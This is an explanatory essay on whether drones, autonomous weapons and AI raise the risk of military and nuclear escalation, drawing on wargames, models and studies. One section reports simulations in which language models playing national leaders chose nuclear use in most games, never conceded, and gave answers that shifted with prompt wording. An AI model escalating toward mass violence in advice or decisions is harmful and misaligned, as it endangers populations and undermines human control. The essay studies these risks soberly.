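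*In Russia's Long Drone Shadow* (Zvenyhorodskyi, 2026) regards the incursions as tests of Europe's defences and warns that Moscow may send far more drones against the rest of Europe after a pause in the fighting in Ukraine. It is uncertain how much of the increase in incursions comes from having no pilots to lose. Russia also has many more cheap long-range drones than it did a few years ago, and some may cross a border by mistake.

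Leaders might also send drones mainly where little is at stake, which would make drones look safer than they are. Lin-Greenberg replies that China uses drones to monitor contested areas of the East and South China Seas, and that the United States has sent them to the Baltics. So leaders do send drones to dangerous places, but the average drone flight may still be less provocative than the average crewed one.

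His later book, *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025), combines the wargames and surveys with American and Israeli cases. It adds two reasons why drones might limit escalation. Drones gather intelligence that can head off a more serious clash, and a drone attack offends the target country's honour less than an attack by crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg writes that drones do not prevent war and calls his predictions "probabilistic rather than deterministic", which is more cautious than the publisher's claim that the findings "prove conclusively" that drones are far less destabilising than people commonly argue.

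### More incidents, each less dangerous

If drones make incidents more frequent but each one less likely to escalate, the total risk of escalation could rise or fall. Suppose two rivals have ten incidents a year involving crewed aircraft, each with a 10% chance of escalating. They then switch to drones, which lowers the chance to 2% but multiplies the number of incidents. The numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that the incidents are independent.

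| Incidents in a year | Chance that each escalates | Expected escalations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 crewed | 10% | 1.0 | 65% |
| 40 uncrewed | 2% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 60 uncrewed | 2% | 1.2 | 70% |

Drones make this rivalry safer if they cause fewer than fifty incidents a year, and more dangerous if they cause more. Showing only that drones fly more often, or only that governments react mildly to losing them, therefore doesn't establish whether the total risk rises or falls. The wargames give a rough idea of how much the risk per incident might fall, but not of how many more incidents to expect between real rivals.

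The effect on escalation also depends on what each drone replaces. If ten of the forty uncrewed incidents take the place of crewed ones, those ten cut the expected escalations from 1.0 to 0.2. The other thirty, which would not have happened without drones, add 0.6. Lin-Greenberg's claim about restraint applies to drones that replace crewed aircraft. He cites a contrary argument by Jason Lyall, who thinks that cheap drones working alongside ordinary forces make it easier to reopen frozen conflicts. Both could be right, because Lyall is describing a force that adds drones without giving up any other capability.

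The example assumes that the sixtieth incident is no more dangerous than the first, but the risk may rise as attacks continue. Drawing on the war in Ukraine, Iran's regional strategy and crises between India and Pakistan, Dar (2026) argues in *Cost Asymmetry And Escalation Dynamics* that sustained attacks with cheap weapons use up expensive defences, leave less time for decisions and may lower the threshold for escalation. If the risk were 2% for each of the first thirty incidents and 4% for each of the next thirty, the expected total would be 1.8 instead of 1.2. Dar intends his framework mainly for long conventional wars, so it may apply less to occasional peacetime incidents.

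The example also counts all escalations equally, whether they are sanctions or an invasion. Lin-Greenberg says drones have added new rungs to the escalation ladder, the series of steps between a diplomatic protest and all-out war. These intermediate steps let governments hurt each other without going further, but smaller steps may also make it easier to keep escalating. Defense Priorities' *Rise of the AI Soldiers* (2026) gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Sending a crewed US Navy ship to break it would be a bold move. Sending an uncrewed submersible would feel less confrontational, and so would a Chinese decision to sink it. The two navies would then have started shooting, whereas using a crewed ship might have deterred both governments from taking the first step.

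### Could a major war be cheap?

The drone incidents all fall short of war. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a doctoral dissertation published by the American research institute RAND in July 2026, examines whether autonomous weapons could make a government choose war deliberately. Its author submitted it in August 2023, so it can't cover the fighting since then.

The dissertation uses a game-theoretic model of major powers confronting each other over a third country. In such a model, each side's choices follow from its aims and what it expects the other to do. Autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, lowering the economic costs, or raising the political benefits of fighting. For the government that wants the island, these changes would raise the 60% chance of success, cut the 70 points of cost, or increase the 100 points at stake.

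None of these effects is guaranteed, and each would give America's competitors only a slightly stronger incentive to use force. The incentive follows from the model's assumptions, but the model can't show how often it would change a real decision. The dissertation recommends that the United States improve its chances of winning and lower the cost of mobilising, rather than concentrate on making the fighting cheaper. A rival has more reason to hold back if it believes American forces would come.

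The dissertation also found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for intervention in a hypothetical scenario. Moral arguments influenced support the most. This is evidence against one version of the moral hazard argument, in which robots make it easier for leaders to use force by making war more popular. Public opinion in other countries may respond differently to a war with few casualties. A leader might still value robots for practical reasons, such as a shortage of recruits.

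The expected reduction in losses may also be illusory. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), the RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak include among the six the possibility that AI could make aggression look easier by reducing the human and material losses of war. In a war between major powers, that appearance would probably be false. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that uncrewed weapons do not remove the need for soldiers. It recalls that the American general Matthew Ridgway warned in the 1950s against relying on air and naval forces, and suggests that the West has learned the same lesson from three years of helping Ukraine with everything except ground troops.

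Who gets hurt in a war also depends on what the enemy chooses to attack. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, asks whether replacing people at the front with machines will end human losses in war, or whether the logic of war will still require them. One reason to expect that people will still die is that wars often end when one side would rather give in than continue. If losing its machines doesn't make a country give in, its enemy has a motive to attack soldiers, factories or cities instead.

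Even so, a false belief that uncrewed weapons will keep losses low can do damage, because leaders decide whether to use force based on the losses they expect and discover any further losses only later. The belief would be most dangerous in a dispute where leaders expect a small uncrewed operation to be enough and nobody has planned for its failure.

The other five routes in the RAND list are:

- a shift in the balance of power that creates an opportunity for aggression
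- a preventive attack by a state that fears falling behind
- economic and social upheaval that leaders try to deflect by picking a fight abroad
- an accident or a loss of control over a military system
- wrong or very hawkish advice from decision-support software

Burdette and his colleagues think that none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the risk. Their conclusion covers only major wars, so small clashes could still become more common. It also relies partly on human oversight, which is less effective if the overseer approves whatever the software proposes.

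### If the machine had chosen its own target

The aircraft in Lin-Greenberg's games was remotely controlled and attacked nobody. Research on weapons that choose their own targets started later, and there is less of it. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, wrote that scholars had largely failed to explore the strategic effects of such weapons, and worked through five imagined crises to show where autonomy might matter. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, called for more wargames and for evaluating each new system's potential to cause escalation. Lin-Greenberg still considers the effect of greater autonomy an unanswered question.

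His theory covers the simplest case, in which Katunia shoots down a reconnaissance drone flown by software. The United States would again have lost only a machine, and it should show the same restraint. But if a drone picked its own target and killed four Katunian soldiers, the decision to retaliate would belong to Katunia. It would have lost people, and the absence of danger to Americans would give it no reason to hold back. Katunia might still show restraint if, as the book argues, drone attacks cause less offence, but that argument rests largely on attacks that a person ordered.

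Autonomy could make Katunia's reaction milder. People are usually less angry about an accident than about a deliberate attack, so Washington could blame the software, and a Katunian government that wanted to avoid war could accept the explanation. But Washington could also blame the software for an attack it had intended. If Katunia suspects this, the excuse may only make it angrier.

Katunia would also have a stronger reason to strike back to prevent further attacks. After an attack by a pilot, the United States can promise to change his orders, and Katunia can watch whether the attacks stop. After a software error, even an honest promise may offer little reassurance, because the Americans may not know why the drone chose that target or whether the others would do the same. Destroying the remaining drones on their runway could then look like self-defence, and Katunia would have less time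 to reconsider if its own weapons also fired without human approval.

Lin-Greenberg's method could test this with a few changes to the scenario. The players would represent Katunia, every team would lose four soldiers, and only half the teams would be told that software had picked the target.

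## Can machines escalate a crisis faster than people can stop it?

If Katunia's weapons also fired without human approval, the first exchange could be over before either government had discussed it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how this might happen. Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and favour a ban. They use "autonomous" more narrowly than the American definition does. They would call a Phalanx gun automatic, because it repeats programmed actions in a controlled setting. They are concerned about mobile weapons that can attack many kinds of target over long periods in open surroundings.

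### Two swarms meet

Their scenario starts in a severe political crisis. Each side has sent a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with one another, close to the other's forces. A swarm that waits for a person's approval would probably lose to one that doesn't, so both governments have let software decide when to fire. One swarm's sensors register what looks like an attack, but it might be a glint of sunlight that resembles a rocket flame, a sudden turn by the other swarm, or a malfunction. If the attack is real, drones that don't respond within a fraction of a second may be destroyed, so the software fires. The other side's software detects a genuine attack and fires back, and the forces are already fighting by the time their commanders find out.

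Speed is one of several problems in stopping machines from escalating a crisis, and they don't all have the same remedy. A remote link can add a delay of up to a few seconds, and a person may need minutes to think. Competition between militaries makes it hard to preserve that time. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber warfare. But he conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

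Speed is most dangerous when the software tends to return more fire than it receives. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each shot provokes an average of 1.2 more ten seconds later, and commanders need five minutes to understand the situation and order a halt. By then, one mistaken shot would have led to more than 1,400 others, though a real swarm would run out of ammunition. If each shot provoked only 0.9 more, the exchange would die out after an average of ten shots, however fast the weapons were.

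It is hard to know in advance whether machines will escalate a crisis faster than people can stop it. An armed force can test its own software, but not against the enemy's actual software, which is secret and may change during the war. Altmann and Sauer consider it technically impossible to foresee every outcome when two opposing swarms interact. Slower weapons would give people more time to intervene, but the interaction would be no easier to predict.

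Autonomy may also make signals of restraint harder to interpret. A captain who wants to calm a crisis can turn his ship away or hold fire after a warning shot, and hope the other captain understands. Software might classify the turn as a move to a better firing position. Holding fire also reveals less about a government's intentions if a programmer decided months earlier when the weapon would shoot.

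Finally, swarms may reward whoever attacks first, because they can overwhelm a defence from many directions at once, can be cheap, and put no crew at risk. Altmann and Sauer admit that none of these features is radically new by itself, and that governments don't necessarily use a weapon more because it is cheap, but they think the combination creates an incentive to attack first. They also limit their claim about runaway escalation to conflicts in which both sides have such weapons. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) still held that the strategic and ethical risks outweighed the military benefits.

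### The flash-crash comparison

Altmann and Sauer point out that interactions between programs already spiral out of control in civilian life. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices. Circuit breakers, rules that automatically suspend trading, stopped the collapse from spreading. In April 2011, two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million.

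The textbook shows that programs can get out of control without being especially fast, since its price took weeks to rise. If one program always charges slightly less than its rival, and the other always charges a quarter more, together they would raise a price of $40 to about $23 million in sixty rounds, even though either rule could make sense for a shop. Nobody had bought the book by the time one of the sellers eventually stepped in.

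A flash crash is easier to stop than a clash between two swarms. A stock exchange can halt all its traders together, but as Altmann and Sauer point out, nobody has that authority over two hostile states. A commander who switches off one swarm leaves it exposed to the other, so each side wants its enemy to stop first. Military losses, such as a sunk ship, are also harder to reverse than those of the 2010 crash, when share prices recovered much of their loss the same day and exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades.

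In other ways, the comparison exaggerates the danger. Trading programs affect one another all day through shared prices, and sending an order costs almost nothing. Weapons must be in range, they take time to reach their targets, and supplies run out. A clash between two swarms also becomes a war only if other forces join in, and leaders have often shown restraint after losing only drones. The flash crash is good evidence that programs can interact in ways their designers did not foresee, but it is little help in judging how far a military clash would spread.

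### When striking first looks safer

A government may also start a war deliberately because it thinks waiting is more dangerous. Suppose its leader values peace at P, striking first at F, and being struck first at S, where P > F > S. Let q be the leader's estimate of the chance that the enemy is about to attack.

Striking is worth F. Waiting is worth P if no attack comes and S if one does, so its expected value is (1 − q)P + qS. The leader does better by striking if

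F > (1 − q)P + qS, which rearranges to q > (P − F)/(P − S).

The top of the fraction is what the leader loses by starting a war that would not otherwise have happened, and the bottom is what the leader loses if the enemy strikes first. The table again uses invented numbers to show how automation could move the threshold in either direction.

| Situation | P | F | S | Strike if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
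| Before automation | 0 | −60 | −100 | 0.6 |
| Swarms make striking first less costly | 0 | −40 | −100 | 0.4 |
| Enemy swarms make being struck first worse | 0 | −60 | −150 | 0.4 |
| Automated defences blunt an enemy's first strike | 0 | −60 | −75 | 0.8 |

A leader who puts the chance of an attack at 50% would wait in the first situation and strike in the second, even though the enemy has acted the same way in both. Good defences would give that leader more reason to wait.

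The formula assumes that the leader can only strike or wait, weighs each outcome by its probability, and gets F from striking whether or not the enemy was about to attack. It also assumes that if the leader waits and the enemy attacks, the enemy strikes first. Finally, it treats q as fixed, although each side's estimate of q depends partly on what it thinks the other fears. If both governments know that the threshold has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4, each has more reason to expect an attack, so q may rise as well. Altmann and Sauer expect a similar effect between nuclear powers. Even if a government has little confidence that swarms could destroy its rival's nuclear forces, the possibility would make both sides more nervous.

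The formula also leaves out the chance to learn something by waiting. Take the second situation with q at 0.5, where striking is worth −40 and waiting is worth −50. Suppose that an hour's wait would reveal for certain whether an attack was coming and still leave time to strike first. Half the time the leader would find no attack and keep the peace, which is worth 0, and half the time the leader would strike and get −40. Waiting would then be worth −20, so the leader should wait. Real checks are never that reliable, but faster weapons can make a first strike more attractive by leaving no time to check.

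### A wargame with fast weapons

RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* describes an exploratory wargame about a conventional conflict. Players commanded AI-enabled and autonomous forces and could choose how much autonomy to give them. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

Players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve. Letting a weapon fire without approval can show commitment because it gives up some control, but that also makes a mistake harder to stop. The report adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals of de-escalation. It suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although an ally might not see a switch to uncrewed forces as a weaker commitment.

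One game can reveal a possibility that planners had overlooked. It can't show how often fast weapons would cause escalation, or whether the same players would have escalated with slower ones, because they didn't play a second version for comparison.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

More recent games have replaced the human players with language models. They test how software might respond to threats and to chances to back down if a government used it for advice or let it make decisions. They don't test reaction speed, because the models take turns and nothing happens while they produce an answer.

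In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In earlier simulations from 2024 by Rivera and colleagues, all five models escalated at first, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

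In each turn of Payne's game, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. They chose from thirty actions that ranged from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and population. Any nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of being replaced by a more extreme one in an "accident". Only the model whose action was replaced was told that it was an accident.

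Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents that escalated lesser nuclear actions by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight forms of concession or withdrawal. The most conciliatory thing the models did was return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they chose 45 times, or in 6.9% of their decisions. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

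The 95% figure probably needs some correction, because it may include games in which a model only threatened nuclear use. Payne counts a game as tactical nuclear use if it reached a certain level on the scale of actions. Two threats of strategic attack rank above that level, although carrying out a threat would be a further step. Claude explained one of these threats as a way to stay below actual nuclear use.

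The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory won the game. The scenario texts also encouraged it. In one, the models read that backing down would look like weakness to their allies. In another, they read that failing to act pre-emptively meant "certain destruction" and that success required "decisive nuclear action", so a model that chose nuclear weapons in that scenario was partly following instructions.

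Still, the rules alone did not determine how far the games escalated. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in the scenario about allies, the game lasted the full forty turns and neither side went beyond hinting that it might use nuclear weapons, even though one was slowly losing territory. GPT-5.2 reached the level that Payne counts as nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The two kinds of game used different stories, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

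### Do these games measure models or prompts?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between language models provide data about language models, while a wargame is useful because it shows how people reason under pressure. They attribute the escalation to the texts on which the models are trained. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, to make their threats credible, and their private doubts rarely reach the training texts.

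In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States suspect that escalation comes from the design of the games instead. They ran their own game, a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in which the models set their own aims and could propose any move. The models avoided war, though they did carry out nuclear demonstrations. When the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Nuclear strikes occurred only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they can't yet tell which explanation is right.

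The language of a prompt can affect whether a model chooses a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game. The opponent could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. With the same English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to do all its reasoning in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

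A much larger test found almost no nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. Each model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, but chose to threaten it in 8% to 22%.

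GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its record depends heavily on the task.

| Study | Task | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power through a crisis | Reached the level counted as nuclear use in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a nuclear power through a crisis | Reached that level in every game |
| Touchent | Advise on the last move against an opponent who cannot retaliate | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |
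| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers |

The percentages come from different measures, so they aren't directly comparable. None of them shows GPT-5.2's general tendency to use nuclear weapons, let alone the chance that a state would use them.

Defenders of the games reply that the models are worth studying for their own sake. League and Dawson expect teams of people and AI to make many future decisions, in which case the AI's advice matters even if it is nothing like a person's. Payne expects militaries to use AI to assess escalation and communicate in a crisis, though he doesn't suggest that language models should make nuclear decisions. Sensitivity to the prompt doesn't make the results reassuring either, because real governments also have aims and deadlines, and a staff officer who writes them into a prompt may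 not realise how much they affect the answer.

Models can also give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order. On average, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asked only once could not detect this inconsistency. The models also chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries' real nuclear doctrines differ.

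Other AI simulations have produced more limited wars. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports that nuclear use, when it occurred, was usually limited and aimed at military operations, and that most games ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining rather than outright victory. These results are compatible with Payne's, since all-out nuclear war was also rare in his games, but even a war in which only a few nuclear weapons explode would be a catastrophe.

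### The case that AI could steady a crisis

People facing a rival with AI may be more cautious than the models were. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, criticizes many warnings about "flash wars" for relying on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and wargames meant only as illustrations. It begins its own case for stability by arguing that rivals can misjudge each other's strength and intentions, and that software that helps them see more accurately should make a war by miscalculation less likely.

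In early 2023, CSIS ran a game to test the effect of AI with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green, a nuclear power that has to protect its ally Orange from Purple, another nuclear power. The organisers had scripted Purple's moves so that it escalated in every round, from a dispute to limited strikes on Orange and then to large attacks on both Orange and Green. They randomly assigned the players to two groups. One knew how much AI Purple used in its military and government, while the other knew only that Purple had some.

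Both groups met the first crisis with a mix of diplomacy, intelligence gathering and other pressure. There was no statistically significant difference in how forcefully they responded or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation later on. Players worried that Purple's warning software might wrongly flag extra surveillance as preparation for an attack, so they looked for direct ways to reassure Purple's leaders.

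But the groups did differ in the last round. Players who did not know the extent of Purple's AI capabilities chose significantly stronger conventional attacks. They hoped that escalating would end the fighting and make up for what they did not know. CSIS sees this as a possible new form of inadvertent escalation, in which a state tests its rival's capabilities to reduce its own uncertainty.

The findings support a narrower conclusion than CSIS's claim that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. Both groups faced a rival with AI and differed in how certain they were about it, so the game did not compare crises with and without AI. With only 29 players, it could also have missed a sizeable effect. People made every decision for Green, and the organisers had written Purple's in advance, so automated weapons had no chance to react to each other in ways that surprised people.

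CSIS also argues that warning software would be slow to predict war because wars are rare in the data it learns from. That might prevent some false alarms, which are most dangerous when they concern nuclear missiles. But the software may also miss a real attack, and if designers adjust it to catch more attacks, it will raise more false alarms. More information helps stabilize a crisis only if it is accurate and arrives in time to be used.

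### Limits on area, time and targets

Designers can also restrict what weapons can do without slowing them down. Altmann and Sauer say existing defensive systems work within tight limits on time, place and target. For example, a gun that can only shoot at missiles approaching its own ship may still fire by mistake, with terrible results, but it can't attack a retreating fleet.

Each kind of limit interrupts the exchange between the swarms in a different way. A limit on area could stop a drone from crossing a border to pursue an attacker. A time limit could switch it off after ten minutes unless a person renews its permission, so a fight nobody had ordered would stop for lack of approval. A limit on targets could let it shoot down incoming drones but not attack the ship that launched them. In the earlier example, if such limits cut the average response from 1.2 shots to 0.9, the exchange would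 die out by itself, even if the commanders took as long to react as before.

An enemy can exploit these limits, though. One who discovers the border rule can fire from the other side of the border, and one who learns of the time limit can wait until it expires. The fault that caused the first shot may also make the limits fail. If the software misidentifies a crewed aircraft as a missile, a rule that permits attacks only on missiles won't protect the crew.

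Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement among the leading military powers to keep swarms apart and rule out attacks on targets such as nuclear weapons. They doubt that states would accept the loss of capability. Checking compliance would also be difficult, because autonomy may depend on a software setting that a state could change back within minutes of an inspection. They suggest that weapons keep secure records of the data and commands exchanged with their operators, which investigators could examine after a suspected violation. These records could help establish who broke the rules, but investigators would examine them too late to prevent the first exchange of fire.

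A government can limit its own weapons without any agreement, which reduces the risk that they start a fight by mistake. But a rival that can't see the limit has no reason to lower its estimate q of the chance of attack. Distance is easier to verify than a limit of this kind. If both sides keep their swarms a hundred kilometres apart, each can check the gap by radar, and commanders have a chance to call each other in the time the drones take to cross it.

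## Does automation weaken nuclear deterrence?

Because of the distance missiles must travel, a government that detects an attack has traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check the warning and choose a response, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). It can be cautious if its second-strike capability is secure, but if it doubts that its weapons would survive, it has a reason to fire before the incoming missiles land.

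Automation could affect both early warning of an attack and the survival of nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) considers four ways automation might make nuclear war more likely and offers a counterargument to each. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, concedes that the counterarguments are as theoretical as the concerns, because armed forces have barely begun to bring modern AI into their nuclear systems.

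### False alarms and the officer on duty

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko falsely reported an incoming American nuclear attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz thinks a nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. That is hard to establish, because Petrov could not launch anything himself. Officers above him might also have doubted the alarm, and the Soviet leadership would still have had to order retaliation.

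Oko did not use machine learning, but a newer system could learn to recognise an attack from examples. No large collection of real nuclear attacks exists, so its designers would have to simulate them. The system might then fail in a situation that the simulations left out, and an enemy might hack or deceive it. According to Horowitz, these weaknesses could become dangerous if an armed force trusted the system enough to do without a watch officer, or kept an officer who simply accepted the system's answer.

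In reply, he asks why an armed force would automate all of its early warning. Armed forces test their systems, want full control over their most destructive weapons, and know the consequences of an accidental launch. Software that only assists the officer could even lower the risk, because an earlier warning gives leaders more time to question it.

### How much to believe an alarm

How far anyone should trust an alarm depends on how rare attacks are as well as on how good the system is. Take an invented system that detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, and suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. The chance that an alarm is real is then

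(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

In a million days, or about 2,740 years, the system would face one attack and raise about 100 false alarms. If engineers made false alarms ten times rarer, the system would raise about ten, and about 9% of its alarms would be real.

The next table shows how often, on average, a false alarm would be mistaken for a real attack. The last column includes an officer who recognises nine out of ten false alarms.

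| Warning system | Nobody checks the alarm | An officer checks it |
|---|---|---|
| One false alarm in 10,000 days | Every 27 years | Every 274 years |
| One false alarm in 100,000 days | Every 274 years | Every 2,740 years |

A government that buys the better system and removes the officer faces the same risk from false alarms as before. The same is true if it keeps the officer but the officer learns to accept whatever the system reports. Officers could easily come to overtrust the system, because with one false alarm in 274 years, most would retire without ever seeing it make a mistake.

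How much trust an alarm deserves also depends on the political situation. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in 1,000 on a given day, an alarm from the original system is real about 91% of the time. In practice, false alarms may also become more common as both sides move their forces. Nobody knows the true chance of an attack, and software is unlikely to supply it. Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), writing for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observe in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* that predictive systems may be good at calculating where a missile will land but fail to infer what a government intends.

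An officer can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real attack. A country with submarines that can retaliate the next day can still have a deterrent after this mistake. But a country that has to launch its missiles before the enemy's arrive could lose all of them, so its government has more reason to act on a warning that is probably false.

### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

The Soviet Union had another answer to the fear of losing everything in a first strike. According to most accounts, if its Perimeter system detected signs of a nuclear attack, it would notify the General Staff and wait for an answer. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets carrying the launch order to officers on watch. Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

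On this account, people would still have carried out the launch, but no leader would have decided on it at the time. Horowitz compares the system with the American one for sending emergency orders, which also automated the delivery of a launch order, but only after a person had activated the system.

Perimeter could have made an accidental war either less or more likely. A leader who expects retaliation even if he dies has less need to launch on an unconfirmed warning. But if the system wrongly detected an attack while its link to the General Staff was down, it could have handed over launch authority in peacetime. The two failures are unlikely to coincide by chance, though a single cyberattack or large accident might cause both.

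### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Countries hide some of their nuclear missiles on submarines or mobile trucks so that an enemy can't destroy them all at once. Drones could watch for these trucks for long periods, and software could combine their pictures with other intelligence almost as it arrives. A navy could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to detect submarines as they pass. The US Office of Naval Research's Task Force Ocean programme sought to collect ocean data and train software to track better than people can.

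A navy may want autonomous systems that track submarines simply to fight better. But a rival that believes its submarines are no longer safe may feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons early in a crisis, even if the tracking works badly.

Horowitz replies that finding a launcher is only the first step. The attacker must track all the launchers across a large country at the same moment, pass their positions to its forces, and hit them before they move. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour travels nearly seven kilometres in ten minutes. Small uncrewed underwater vehicles have little power or space for equipment, and communication under water is difficult. A navy would need so many sensors that better batteries and smaller electronics would matter as much as better AI.

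This reply is stronger for some countries than for others. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The attacker then has a 60% chance of destroying every launcher in a force of ten, but only a 0.6% chance if the force has 100. Real attempts would not be independent, since a single flaw in the tracking software could make many of them fail, and one good intelligence source could reveal where many launchers are.

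SIPRI reaches a similar conclusion without giving numbers. It expects large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable. It also thinks China's nuclear build-up is probably due in part to concern about advanced American conventional weapons, which are likely to become more autonomous.

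### Nuclear weapons without a crew

Every nuclear missile is uncrewed after launch, but Poseidon, a Russian underwater vehicle formerly called Status-6, would be uncrewed long before any decision to attack. President Putin said in 2018 that it would carry "massive nuclear ordnance". In theory, it could wait for years near the US coast. Horowitz notes a dispute over whether Poseidon exists and how close it is to deployment. Russian sources have also speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers.

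Such weapons appeal to a government that worries about whether it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. An uncrewed submarine doesn't have to bring a crew home, so it could stay hidden for much longer. Horowitz argues that, for a country with few nuclear weapons, this could make retaliation more reliable and a crisis more stable.

The objection to uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines is that something may go wrong when nobody is aboard to make a judgment. A crewed submarine can also lose contact with its headquarters, but its officers can discuss whether a garbled message is an order to fire. An uncrewed one would have to follow instructions written months or years earlier. If these told it to do nothing without a clear signal, an enemy could prevent it from firing by blocking the signal, but if they told it to attack after a long silence, a broken antenna could start a war.

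Horowitz expects most governments to avoid the problem because they value control over their nuclear weapons more than endurance. The head of the US Air Force's nuclear forces said in 2016 that he liked having a man in the loop and planned for the new B-21 bomber to have a crew, particularly because of its nuclear role. Horowitz admits that Russia is a large exception.

### When a conventional war moves too fast

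The fourth danger can arise even without AI in nuclear systems. If automated conventional forces can win a war very quickly, the losing government may fear that it won't have time to decide carefully whether to use its nuclear weapons, or that an attack will kill its leaders first. It might respond by preparing to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land, or by giving commanders advance permission to fire. Both measures protect its ability to retaliate, but they also increase the chance that a mistake will lead to a nuclear launch.

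Horowitz replies that governments already plan for conventional defeat, since it is one of the main situations in which they might use nuclear weapons. Losing a conventional war faster than expected doesn't by itself destroy the weapons that deter a nuclear attack. He concedes that the argument is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because an attack on one is then an attack on the other.

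SIPRI gives examples of the overlap between nuclear and conventional systems, which specialists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system can launch missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads. A country that used AI to plan a better cyberattack on an early-warning satellite could escalate a conflict inadvertently if it meant only to blind the enemy's conventional forces but the enemy concluded that its nuclear deterrent was under attack.

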